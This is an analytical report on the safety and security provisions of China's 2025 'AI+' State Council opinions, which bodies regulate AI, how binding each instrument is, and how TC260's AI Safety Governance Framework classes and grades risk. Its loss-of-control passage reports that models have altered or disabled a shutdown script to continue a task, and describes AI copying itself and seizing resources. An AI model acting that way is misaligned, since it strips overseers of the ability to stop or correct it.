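# Safety and security provisions in China's AI+ plan and their link to AI safety governance

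## The AI+ plan and the bodies that regulate AI in China

The "Artificial Intelligence+" initiative, or AI+, is the Chinese government's programme for using AI in most of the economy, in public services and in government by 2030. Its main text is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), or the AI+ opinions, issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, as Document No. 11 of that year. The State Council dated the text 21 August 2025, published it on 26 August, and addressed it to provincial governments and its own ministries. Nearly all of it concerns adoption. Two paragraphs near the end deal with regulation and risk, and how much they matter depends on which bodies have to act on them and on the legal force of this kind of document.

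The name echoes "Internet Plus", a strategy of 2015 for moving shops, taxis and restaurants online. AI was then only the eleventh item on the list, as the newsletter commentary Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* points out. Ten years later the State Council gave AI six fields of its own:

- Science and technology, with large scientific models and faster discovery.
- Industry, from product design and factory control to farm machinery.
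- Consumption, including connected cars, AI phones, household robots and companion apps.
- People's livelihoods, which covers work, schooling and health care.
- Governance, which covers city management, government services, disaster warning and public security.
- Global cooperation, meaning shared technology and international rules under the United Nations.

Another part of the document lists eight kinds of support: models, data, computing power, conditions for applications, open source, talent, policy and regulation, and security. The support for open source favours open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

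The plan aims for the penetration of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. For 2035, the State Council set the goal of a full transition to an "intelligent economy and smart society", without a numerical target.

The State Council gave no denominator for the percentages, which could refer to people, households, firms or devices. Geopolitechs takes the 2027 figure to mean more than 70% of people in China. The English translation published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) uses "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, but this difference comes from the translation. The Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), uses the same word (普及率) for both years.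 It applies the word to applications "such as" smart devices and agents, so the list of what counts is also open-ended. Officials could therefore use quite different evidence to declare the targets met.

Newer official data put the overall penetration of AI in "key industries" above 80%, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), a state news agency report of 1 December. Because this figure covers industries, it does not show how close the country is to 70% for devices and agents.

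### Who coordinates and who regulates

The State Council ranks above the other bodies discussed here. It issues administrative regulations, can change or annul a ministry's rules, and decides which rule applies when the rules of two ministries conflict. These powers come from the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in which the National People's Congress, the national legislature, sets out who may make which kind of rule.

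The State Council gave "overall coordination" of AI+ to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), its planning body. The NDRC organises flagship projects and promotes pilot bases, where firms can try out AI applications before using them at scale. Xinhua counts more than 30 national bases so far. At a press conference on 3 November 2026, NDRC officials promised to deepen the initiative through 2030 and to keep building bases in manufacturing, energy, transport and health care (China Daily, *Use of AI to expand across industries*, 2026).

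The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of AI services. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, calls it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC can write binding rules, and it runs the security assessment and filing (registration) system that many public AI services must go through.

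Two technical bodies work under the CAC. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts technical standards and publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures. CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre, coordinates responses to network incidents and supplies technical expertise, but it does not make binding rules. It organised the drafting of version 2.0 of the Framework in 2025, according to the CAC announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre among the drafters of that version, but not CNCERT-CC. The list is not exhaustive, so CNCERT-CC may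 still have contributed.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) makes industrial policy, oversees many industry standards, and has a wide role in AI. Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026) reports that officials at an August press conference said nearly 200 key AI standards had already been formulated, and that MIIT vice minister Xin Guobin spoke of organising several cities to carry out AI ethics reviews.

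The NDRC coordinates AI adoption, while the CAC regulates AI services. Neither can overrule the other by issuing its own rules, because the Legislation Law gives the rules of different departments equal authority within their respective scopes. Where a matter falls to more than one department, they must issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation. The State Council, which also set the adoption targets, could cancel a CAC requirement.

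In practice, the jobs of promoting AI and regulating it overlap. The CAC, the regulator, and the NDRC were both among the co-issuers of the "AI + Manufacturing" opinions, an adoption plan that MIIT (2026) posted in January. An NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, said at the November press conference that China would strengthen AI regulation in the five years to 2030. The division of labour is good evidence of which body holds which policy tools, but much weaker evidence of which body prevails when the two aims conflict, since ministries mostly have those arguments in private.

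### Which documents bind a company

Official texts on AI in China come in several forms, and companies face no penalty for ignoring some of them. The table lists the forms from most to least binding.

| Instrument | Who issues it | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Any kind of penalty, up to detention of individuals |
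| Administrative regulation | State Council | Any penalty short of detention |
| Departmental rule | A ministry, or a body such as the CAC | Penalties within the range that laws and regulations set; where none exist, a warning, public criticism or a capped fine |
| Mandatory national standard | State Council, or a body it authorises | A ban on selling the product or service, civil liability, penalties under product and consumer law |
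| Recommended standard | The national standardisation authority, or a ministry for its own industry | Nothing, unless the company has announced that it follows the standard |
| Technical document | A standards committee such as TC260 | Nothing |

The first three rows follow the order set by the Legislation Law, and their penalties follow the National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021). Provinces and cities have their own instruments, which rank below the State Council's regulations.

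Departmental rules, such as the CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI, matter most for AI services today. A department may add to the obligations of citizens or companies only if it has grounds in a law or in a regulation, decision or order of the State Council. If no law or regulation covers the conduct, the State Council also caps the fine that a department's rules can set.

Standards get their force from a separate statute, the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Companies must follow mandatory standards, while the state "encourages" the use of recommended ones. But a company that announces that it follows a recommended standard becomes liable under civil law if its product falls short. Technical committees such as TC260 draft recommended national standards, and the standardisation authority issues them.

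The Framework ranks lower still, as a TC260 technical document that is not yet a standard of any kind. Sheehan and Singer liken it to the voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. Geopolitechs thinks the CAC deliberately avoided rushing into new hard law after its generative AI rules and used TC260's yearly updates to maintain its influence.

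"Opinions" have no row in the table because they are not addressed to companies. A Library of Congress (2014) guide to Chinese legal documents lists "opinions", along with "circulars" and "notices", among the usual titles of regulatory documents, which the law on legislation does not govern and which should not have the force of law. The title alone is not decisive, according to the guide, but the form of the AI+ opinions also suggests that they belong to this class. The premier promulgates an administrative regulation by signing an order of the State Council, whereas the AI+ opinions have only a document number. Under Article 16 of the penalty law, no normative document other than a law, regulation or rule may establish a penalty, so regulators cannot fine a company for breaching the AI+ opinions. They can fine a company over something the opinions also mention, such as filing, but only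 under another instrument that imposes the duty.

The CAC probably could not cite the AI+ opinions alone as grounds for a new duty. The grounds must be a law or a State Council regulation, "decision" or "order". Decisions and orders are formal types of document with their own uses. An order, for example, is used to issue regulations or announce major compulsory measures, according to the official *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*, which the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China reproduces. The AI+ opinions are neither a decision nor an order, at least by name.

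For officials, the same text is an instruction from above, and they have acted on it. In December 2025 the Chongqing Municipal People's Government issued *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), a plan to implement Document No. 11, and told its districts and departments to carry out the plan conscientiously. It aims to reach the 70% target in 2026, a year earlier than the national plan, and more than 80% in 2027. This is only one city, but its officials treated the national target as a minimum.

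Pressure on officials can affect companies even without fines. Brookings' *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents* describes how regulatory documents often affect people's rights and obligations, although they are not subject to the more open procedures that apply to binding rules. The State Council tightened control over these documents in 2018, with requirements for their content and a legality check before adoption, and someone who contests an official action can now ask a court to review the regulatory document behind it. With AI+, officials are more likely to influence companies through money. The State Council asked for more public funding for AI and greater use of government procurement, so a firm that adopts AI slowly may miss out on contracts or support. A firm that neglects a safety passage in the AI+ document faces no penalty under that document, and the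 passage will affect the firm only if a regulator turns it into a rule or an official makes it a condition of funding.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety (protection from accidental harm) and security (protection from deliberate harm). In a note to the AI+ opinions, CSET's translator explains that they used their discretion in choosing between "safety", "security" and "safety and security". CSET's translation of the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* has a similar note.

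Translating *anquan* as "safety" or "security" changes how a text reads. The State Council's overall requirements include *anquan kekong* (安全可控), which CSET translates as "security and controllability" and Geopolitechs as "safe controllability". The first suggests protection against hostile powers, while the second suggests AI that behaves as intended. *Anquan* also appears in TC260's name, where the usual English is "cybersecurity", and in the title of its Framework, where the usual English is "safety". The number of times "safety" appears in an English translation therefore depends partly on the translator's choices.

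Many AI risks would fall on both sides of the English distinction between safety and security anyway. Sheehan and Singer found two worries about open-weight models in version 2.0 of the Framework. A defect in a base model can spread to everything that developers build on it, which is a safety problem, and criminals can use an open model to train a malicious one, which is a security problem. The same version covers loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside effective human direction and people cannot readily stop it. This could result from an engineer's mistake, an attack, or possibly something else.

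*Anquan* also has a political side. Sheehan and Singer judge that control over politically sensitive content was the main driver of China's binding AI rules up to late 2025, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. A Chinese requirement for "AI *anquan*" may therefore concern a faulty medical diagnosis or a forbidden opinion about the Party, and readers have to check the details of the rule to see which.

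## What the AI+ opinions say about safety and security

The word *anquan* occurs twelve times in the Chinese text of the AI+ opinions. Five of these are in a passage about using AI for policing, dealing with disasters and protecting national security. The State Council divided the opinions into 14 numbered items, six on fields of use followed by eight on kinds of support. Most of the text on making AI itself safe is in items 13 and 14.

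### Item 14: risks from AI itself

In the first of Item 14's two sentences, the State Council calls for stronger security capabilities in model algorithms, data resources, infrastructure and application systems. It names three sources of risk: "black box" models, whose route from question to answer people cannot follow; hallucinations, which are false outputs that look convincing; and algorithmic discrimination (算法歧视), which CSET's translation softens to "algorithmic bias". The State Council wants "forward-looking assessment", monitoring and handling of these risks so that AI applications become compliant, transparent and trustworthy.

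Forward-looking assessment presumably means looking for problems before they do harm. The State Council did not say who should carry out the assessment, or whether it should happen before a company trains a model, before the company releases it, or before a hospital starts using it. It also did not say what result would be bad enough to stop a deployment.

The second sentence calls for systems of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Such systems would need someone to collect incident reports, a threshold for issuing warnings, and an authority that can order a response, but Item 14 provides for none of these. The rest of the sentence describes a style of regulation that combines government guidance, industry self-discipline, an "inclusive and prudent" approach, and management by category and grade. "Inclusive" here means tolerant of new products and businesses. Management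 by category and grade means sorting AI applications by type and risk level and applying stricter measures at higher levels, but the State Council set no categories or levels.

The law firm Zhong Lun, in *“AI+” Initiative*, thinks China may be deliberately permissive, letting businesses experiment and learn from their mistakes as long as they keep to a bottom line of security. The wording of the opinions fits this reading. But the State Council did not define the bottom line, which can only restrain companies that know what it is.

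The list of three risks ends with the character 等 ("and so on"), so officials can add to it. *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern to Promote the Safe and Orderly Development* (2025), a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, adds deepfakes, privacy leaks, AI-driven cyberattacks, attacks that exploit a model's weak robustness, and content that conflicts with "mainstream values". It calls all these risks temporary challenges that better explainability, alignment and risk assessment will resolve, a prediction the State Council did not make.

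### Rules, tests and tolerance for error

Half of item 13 is about money, and the "risk" in its first sentence is that the state loses what it invests in AI. In the third sentence, the State Council calls for better laws, regulations and codes of ethics, and for legislation on the "healthy development" of AI, but names no law and sets no date. In the fourth, it asks officials to "optimise" (优化) the systems for security assessment and filing.

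That last sentence of the two items probably matters most in practice, because the CAC already requires many public AI services to go through those systems. Officials could "optimise" a security assessment by making the tests harder or by making approval faster, and it is unclear which they intend. Because the plan promotes rapid adoption, a company might reasonably hope for less paperwork.

In item 7, the State Council calls for a system of model capability assessment to help developers improve their models from one version to the next. A regulator could use similar tests to look for dangerous abilities, but item 7 contains no such instruction. The State Council uses the same Chinese word for assessment (评估) to mean a performance test in item 7, a regulator's check in item 13 and a search for future risks in item 14.

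The exact phrase "risk assessment" (风险评估) occurs only once in the document, in a sentence about jobs. In CSET's translation, officials use AI to assess employment risk, while in Geopolitechs' translation they assess the employment risk of AI applications. The second reading fits better because the rest of the sentence is about reducing the impact on employment.

In Item 10, the State Council calls for faster work on AI standards in key fields and for coordination of standards across industries and countries, but it does not ask for safety standards in particular. Three days after the opinions were published, NDRC official Zhang Kailin described the purpose of future standards as data sharing, model interoperability and coordinated growth, according to Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025). The State Council also calls for better management of "trial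 and error" and "fault tolerance" when organisations apply AI. It does not specify which faults officials should tolerate, though they would presumably want to treat a wasted budget differently from a misdiagnosed patient.

### Caution by field of use

The State Council lists "security and controllability" (安全可控) last among five things it wants to strengthen across the whole initiative, after planning, systematic deployment, policies for each sector, and openness and sharing. The phrase can cover where chips come from as well as how models behave. Another state-press commentary, Science and Technology Daily's *Promoting the Effective Implementation of the “AI Plus” Initiative* (2025), divides it into two tasks, which are self-reliance in AI hardware, software and core technologies, and publicity and "risk guidance" to keep public discussion of AI positive and rational. Neither task includes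 testing models, although the commentary calls elsewhere for strict safety standards and more AI security research.

The State Council varied its caution by field, and the differences are not what a ranking by danger to the public would produce:

- Government offices should adopt AI in a "safe, steady, and orderly" way (安全稳妥有序). In the very next sentence, the State Council wants to accelerate the use of AI in public tendering.
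- AI for assisted diagnosis, health management and health insurance services should spread in an "orderly" way.
- Schools should build AI into every element and stage of teaching. This sentence has no qualifier at all.
- Companies should speed up the development of companion apps, and AI should provide emotional comfort and help with care of the elderly and of children. The State Council attached no caution here either.

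The document's strongest caution applies to government offices, and it doesn't explain why. The wording is weak evidence of what ministries later required of schools or hospitals, but a school official who read only this document would find encouragement and no warning.

Under science and technology, the State Council asks scholars in philosophy and the social sciences to study how AI affects human judgement and ethical norms, and to develop a theory of "AI for good". This is a research agenda and doesn't place conditions on the use of AI.

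In the passage on global cooperation, the State Council supports the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance. It calls for a framework with broad participation, closer alignment of rules and technical standards, and joint assessment of application risks to "ensure" that AI development is safe, reliable and controllable. "Ensure" (确保) is the document's firmest verb about safe AI, but the measures in this passage depend on other countries' agreement. The verb appears only one other time, in the closing instruction that regions and departments put the plan into effect.

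The NDRC has since added some detail to the global passage. CCTV+'s *China pledges to promote global cooperation on AI development* (2025) reports that the NDRC promised equal consultations on a widely accepted governance framework at its briefing on 29 August 2025. In July 2026 the NDRC published an action plan for AI cooperation, *人工智能合作发展行动计划* (2026), with eight actions. The one on safety governance covers sharing information about cyber threats, cooperating in emergencies, preventing misuse, and researching how to make AI more explainable, transparent and safe.

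### Making AI safe and using AI for security

The table sorts all twelve uses of *anquan* by what the State Council wanted to protect.

| Passage | Uses of *anquan* | What the State Council asks for | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall requirements | 1 | Security and controllability | Unclear: model behaviour, or independence from foreign technology |
| Governance capacity, on government services | 1 | Safe, steady and orderly adoption | Making AI safe to use |
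| Governance capacity, on public security | 5 | AI for workplace safety, disaster relief, policing and national security | Using AI for security, apart from one clause |
| Global cooperation | 1 | Safe, reliable and controllable development | Making AI safe |
| Item 9, on computing power | 1 | A "green and secure" supply | Unclear: protected data centres, or an assured supply |
| Item 13 | 1 | Security assessment and filing | Making AI safe |
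| Item 14 | 2 | Security capabilities | Making AI safe |

The AI+ opinions cover public security in a heading and two sentences. The State Council wants more AI in workplace safety inspection, disaster prevention and relief, public security warnings and the policing of public order. It expects this to improve monitoring, law enforcement, command decisions and rescue work, and to increase the ability to use AI to "maintain and shape" national security. It also wants cyberspace governed with AI that identifies information precisely, judges situations early and handles risks in real time.

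The public-security passage shares much of its vocabulary with item 14, including "monitoring", "warning", "handling" and "risk". But item 14 is about people monitoring AI, while the public-security passage is about officials using AI to monitor factories, floods, online information and people. A keyword count would include both and roughly double the apparent attention to AI safety.

One clause belongs partly to both ideas. The State Council wants a public safety system for "natural persons, digital humans, and intelligent robots", which suggests that robots and digital humans are among the things to be controlled. Science and Technology Daily's commentary on co-governance interprets the clause this way and links it to safe and reliable interaction between humans and machines. But the commentary also quotes a version of the passage's heading, on a "new pattern" of shared security governance,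 as if the State Council were describing how to govern AI. It then puts content review and disaster rescue in the same four-part system as AI regulation.

The distinction matters because a security tool can itself be unsafe. A police system that flags the wrong person has the faults the State Council warns about in item 14, and using more AI in policing creates more chances for such errors. The State Council called for wider use of AI in law enforcement without linking that passage to item 14 or asking there for the tools to be tested first. Item 14 presumably applies to these tools, since it covers application systems in general.

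### What the text leaves out

Several subjects that are prominent in debates about advanced AI do not appear in the AI+ opinions:

- Loss of control. The word "controllable" comes closest, and the State Council did not define it.
- Misuse of the most capable models, for example to plan cyberattacks or design biological weapons.
- Duties on developers, such as testing a model before release, reporting incidents or paying for harm.
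- Safety conditions for open-weight models. Item 11 is devoted to open source and does not contain the word *anquan*.
- Safeguards for people who become dependent on companion apps.
- Any level of risk at which a company or an official would have to stop.

Some of the omissions matter less than others. A list of developers' duties would have had little legal effect in a document that carries no penalties. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released the following month, included both loss of control and the dangers of open-weight models, so Chinese experts and regulators were evidently thinking about them when the State Council issued its plan. The NDRC's cooperation plan of July 2026 also briefly addresses two of the gaps, with a line on misuse and a call for countries to write safety guidelines for open source together. Because of the omissions, though, a local official with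 only Document No. 11 to go by would have no reason to think about these risks.

### How the NDRC explained the safety part

On the day of publication, an NDRC official told reporters that the document was meant to give the market direction, confidence, tangible benefits and acceleration, according to *National Development and Reform Commission* (2025), a summary carried by the news aggregator GMT8 Press. The summary covers safety in one clause, under "direction", about a "dynamic and diverse governance system" that would deal with security risks and challenges to jobs. The NDRC was in effect presenting safety governance as a way to tell companies what to expect.

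On implementation, the NDRC promised to improve laws, application norms and ethical rules, according to a second summary from GMT8 Press. It also promised better management of trial and error, and "bold openness" in key scenarios, which means letting AI companies try out their products in real settings.

The official's reasons for issuing the document also concerned adoption. Economic Information Daily's *Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities Highlighted* (2025) lists them as divergent views on the role of AI, mismatches between supply and demand, and "last-mile" obstacles to practical use. Its final sentence mentions measures against security risks but gives no details.

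At the briefing on 29 August, Zhang's warning was economic. Fortune (2025) quotes Zhang as saying that China would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition", out of concern that provinces would copy one another and waste investment. Huo Fupeng, who directs an innovation centre under the NDRC, called the next one to two years a "critical window" for deploying AI, according to Xinhua.

The fullest explanation came from Zhou Min, deputy director of the State Information Center, in *Opening a New Chapter in China's Intelligent Development with "Artificial Intelligence+"* (2025), a commentary which the NDRC's high-tech department published on 26 August. Zhou made safety the last of five points, calling for a security and compliance system suited to large models and for strict testing and verification in education, health care and transport. Zhou also described a system of protection that would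 combine prevention beforehand, accountability afterwards and technological self-reliance. The calls for strict testing and accountability go beyond the State Council's wording, which attached no caution to AI in education. No ministry had to act on the commentary.

Most of these accounts are condensed press reports, several of them translated, so the officials may have said more about safety than reporters included. The NDRC coordinates adoption, so its emphasis is unsurprising. The CAC might have explained the same document differently.

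### Is safety an afterthought?

Some of the usual evidence for calling safety an afterthought is weak. Item 14 comes last among the substantive items, but safety often comes near the end of Chinese plans. Zhou put it fifth of five, and a draft AI+ plan for 2026 to 2030 by the Chongqing Development and Reform Commission, *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划（2026-2030年）*, covers it in the eighth of nine chapters. The verbs in item 14 are soft ("promote", "strengthen", "establish and improve"), but so are the verbs used for farming and factories. The State Council named no body responsible for safety, but it named none for schools or hospitals either. The NDRC is the only Chinese government body with a named task in the document.

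The goals are better evidence, because safety is not among those for 2027, 2030 or 2035, even as an unnumbered goal. The 70% and 90% adoption targets are the document's only numerical targets for results, and most of the adoption passages have no figure. But the State Council also set unnumbered goals for 2027, including rapid growth of core AI industries, a larger role for AI in public governance and a better system of international cooperation. According to OODA Loop's *China’s State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI*, State Council opinions determine in practice "which objectives will be measured". If so, officials had a number to report for adoption but nothing for safety.

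Opinions set a direction and leave the detail to later rules. On 29 August, the NDRC described the AI+ opinions as only the first step, with more detailed sector plans and standards to follow. Some of that detail has since appeared in the Chongqing draft, which has a chapter on keeping AI safe and controllable, with sections on legal norms, risk prevention and classified supervision, technical foundations, and shared governance. The chapter is about four pages long, compared with fifteen for the chapter on applications.

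Later documents also added detail on adoption, which was sometimes more precise. The NDRC and the National Energy Administration issued opinions on "AI+" energy (2025) to implement Document No. 11, and CSET describes them as a spinoff of the AI+ strategy. The two bodies want at least five specialised large models in deep use across the energy industry by 2027, along with at least ten demonstration projects, a hundred typical application scenarios and a hundred technical standards. In the opinions' overall aims, *anquan* refers to a secure and reliable energy supply. The news outlet Yicai (2026) reports that in November 2026 the NDRC promised to add detail to its plans for key industries and to write a guide to classifying application scenarios.

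In January 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, wrote in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* that traditional management mechanisms were poorly suited to AI safety and that industry urgently needed an overall framework for action. The institute was introducing its own framework, so it had some interest in concluding that one was needed.

The reply explains well why the methods, thresholds and duties are missing, since a ministry can add them later. The CAC's assessment and filing systems also already existed, so the State Council did not have to invent them. "Afterthought" is therefore too strong a word for Chinese AI policy as a whole. But the reply does not explain the missing safety goal, because documents of this kind are meant to set goals. It may be harder to measure safety than to count devices, but the State Council could have set a safety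 goal without a number, as Chongqing's government did a year later. Chongqing's AI plan of July 2026, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）*, repeats the 90% adoption target for 2030 alongside the goal of a "basically sound" safety governance system and regulatory framework.

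## Risk categories and risk grades in the AI Safety Governance Framework

In item 14, the State Council asked for management by category and grade but did not specify any. About three weeks later, on 15 September 2025, TC260 and CNCERT-CC released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which sorts AI risks into three classes and grades them on five levels.

### Who wrote it, and who has to follow it

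CNCERT-CC organised the drafting, but Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgments also list influential technical organisations close to the government, leading laboratories, universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Company engineers know which countermeasures are practical, so their involvement probably made the document more usable. The companies also had an interest in how strictly the document treated their own products.

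The Framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects it to influence companies. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview about version 3.0, Wen says regulators can use the Framework as a yardstick when supervising companies, and thinks customers will trust companies that follow it.

Some foreign guides overstate the Framework's force. *Navigating Global AI Governance*, an article from the IT auditors' professional association ISACA, describes security assessments and audits as "required" according to the risk level. The Framework cannot require them, although other Chinese rules do require security assessments for some services.

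### Three classes of risk

TC260 kept the three classes of version 2.0 in the next version and defined them briefly there, in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). One tax office chatbot could give rise to all three:

- Inherent risks come from weaknesses in the technology, including models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. The chatbot might invent a tax rule.
- Application risks come from people misusing AI or using it maliciously. A fraudster might use the chatbot to write convincing letters from the tax office.
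- Derivative risks are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. The tax office might stop hiring clerks.

Accounts differ on whether the derivative class was new in 2025. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a project that tracks Chinese standards for European standards bodies, counts two classes in version 1.0 and calls the derivative class an addition. Wen agrees, but Geopolitechs lists all three classes under version 1.0. Version 1.0 probably covered the derivative class's subjects without a separate heading, since Sheehan and Singer quote a sentence from it about AI changing people's views on employment, fertility and education.

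Version 2.0 also organises its practical guidelines by stage in the life of an AI system, whereas version 1.0 had separate guidelines for developers, service providers and users. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures. During development, for example, a company should be able to return to an earlier version of a model. Before deployment it should check outside tools for vulnerabilities, and during operation it should keep logs and watermark the output.

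### Four risks and their countermeasures

Most of the Framework pairs risks with technical countermeasures. The quality of these pairs varies considerably, and the countermeasures for some of the most serious risks are rather thin.

To address defects that spread from an open-weight base model, the drafters call for stronger assessment of how security flaws travel from foundation models and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. An assessment may find the flaw, but the developer cannot make everyone who has downloaded the model install a corrected copy. Assessment would also do little to stop a criminal who deliberately retrains an open model for fraud. In version 3.0, TC260 acknowledged that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy. It also criticised closed models because outsiders have difficulty auditing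 their safety rules.

The passage on weapons, which Jiang (2025) quotes at length in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describes two ways an AI system can obtain dangerous knowledge. A model may learn the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from its training data, and some systems can also search for documents while they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. According to the passage, terrorists could use such systems to acquire know-how and even to design and make weapons. One countermeasure is to exclude sensitive data in these fields from training. A system with retrieval could still look this information up, so its developer would have to restrict the search as well. Filtering is also difficult because much of the relevant science has peaceful uses.

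On loss of control, the AI Safety Governance Framework does not rule out a sudden leap in machine intelligence, after which an AI system might acquire outside resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humanity for control. The countermeasures include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and an appendix on trustworthy AI adds that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. These precautions are sensible for a system that malfunctions in an obvious way, but a stop button is useful only if somebody notices the problem in time and the system cannot disable the button. A year later, TC260 itself described reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task.

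The risk to labour fits the scheme least well. The drafters wrote that labour was losing value as a factor of production and that demand for traditional labour was falling markedly. Sheehan and Singer give technical countermeasures for the other three risks but none for this one, and it is hard to imagine a technical fix for unemployment. Assessing the risk to employment, as the State Council suggests in the AI+ opinions, is closer to what is needed, although an assessment alone does not prevent job losses.

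Chinese commentators paid most attention to the extreme risks. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered them one of the most important updates and wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Jiang quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who saw a "major leap" from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's website, so it is better evidence of what officials were happy to emphasise than of how well the measures would work.

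### How the grading works

Version 1.0 contained only the concept of grading AI systems. In version 2.0, the drafters set out three factors for grading the risk of an application:

- The application scenario, meaning what people use the AI for and where.
- The level of intelligence, which covers how capable the system is and, presumably, how much it does without a person.
- The scale of the application.

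The five levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. TC260 kept the three factors in version 3.0, where the list ends with 等 ("and so on"), so graders may consider others too. Companies and regulators are supposed to match their precautions to the grade.

The EU's AI Act has four categories, and ISACA's comparison lists the top one as "prohibited", a label that none of the five Chinese levels has. A high grade is therefore a reason for stricter precautions, but regulators would need another rule to ban an application.

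A worked example shows how much the grader has to decide. Suppose a county government runs a chatbot that answers residents' questions about pensions and permits, and a hospital uses an assistant that marks possible tumours on scans for doctors to check. The scores below are illustrative and run from 1 (low) to 5 (extremely serious).

| Factor | County government chatbot | Hospital diagnostic assistant |
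|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | 2: a wrong answer may delay a pension, but an official can correct it | 4: a missed tumour may cost a life |
| Level of intelligence | 1: it only answers questions | 2: it gives advice, and a doctor decides |
| Scale | 3: several hundred thousand residents | 1: one hospital |
| Grade if the grader averages the scores | 2, moderate | 2.3, so also moderate |
| Grade if the highest score decides | 3, considerable | 4, major |

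Averaging the scores puts the two systems on the same level because the small scale of the hospital's system offsets the danger to each patient, even though its mistakes are far more likely to kill somebody. Using the highest score avoids this, but it puts many applications in the upper levels because one high score is enough. A draft national standard of July 2026 would apply the strictest applicable grade, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*.

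The scores are also debatable. The assistant's 2 for intelligence assumes that doctors make the decisions. If busy doctors accept nearly every suggestion, the system is making the diagnoses in practice and should score higher. Its score for scale assumes that the hospital is the right unit, but the supplier may have sold the same model to 500 hospitals, which would then all miss the same kind of tumour.

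The chatbot's scenario score depends on what the grader counts as harm. A safety engineer would worry about wrong pension advice, while a CAC official might worry more about a politically forbidden answer on a government website. *Anquan* covers both concerns, so neither grader would be misusing the method.

A grade given at purchase can also go out of date. If the county turned the chatbot into an agent that submits pension applications for people, the chatbot's intelligence score might rise from 1 to 4. That would raise its average to 3, one level above the hospital's assistant.

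Sheehan and Singer describe the grading system as fairly high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and the drafters expected each sector's regulators to adapt it. For example, a health regulator could decide that anything that influences a cancer diagnosis is at least a major risk. Until regulators do this, two careful people could give the same product different grades, and a company grading its own product has an incentive to choose the lower one.

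Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, described a remedy to CCTV News in September 2026. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would spot-check some of them. But in the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre said that regular professional testing was still lacking for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Wang's centre also helped draft the Framework and had little reason to exaggerate the gaps, so this is fairly strong evidence that officials cannot yet check some of the risks they want to grade.

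### Item 14 beside the Framework

Most phrases in item 14 have a counterpart in the Framework. The table uses Geopolitechs' and SESEC's summaries of version 2.0, along with Sheehan and Singer's account of its appendix. Entries marked "3.0" use TC260's wording from a year later.

| Item 14 of the AI+ opinions | Nearest match in the Framework | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model algorithms, data resources, infrastructure and application systems | Inherent risks in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities, plus application risks (3.0) | Close, with more detail |
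| "Black box" models | Technical measures for explainability | Close |
| Hallucinations | Hallucinated outputs | Same |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Amplification of bias; "algorithmic bias and discrimination" (3.0) | Same |
| Forward-looking assessment, monitoring and handling | Evaluation systems and shared risk databases | Partial |
| Compliant, transparent and trustworthy applications | An appendix of principles for trustworthy AI | Close on trustworthiness |
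| Technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response | The same three terms in the same order (3.0) | Nearly word for word |
| Government guidance and industry self-discipline | Industry self-regulation and channels for public complaints | Partial |
| Inclusive and prudent | The heading of the opening principle (3.0) | Same |
| Management by category and grade | Three classes of risk and five levels | Supplies what item 14 lacks |

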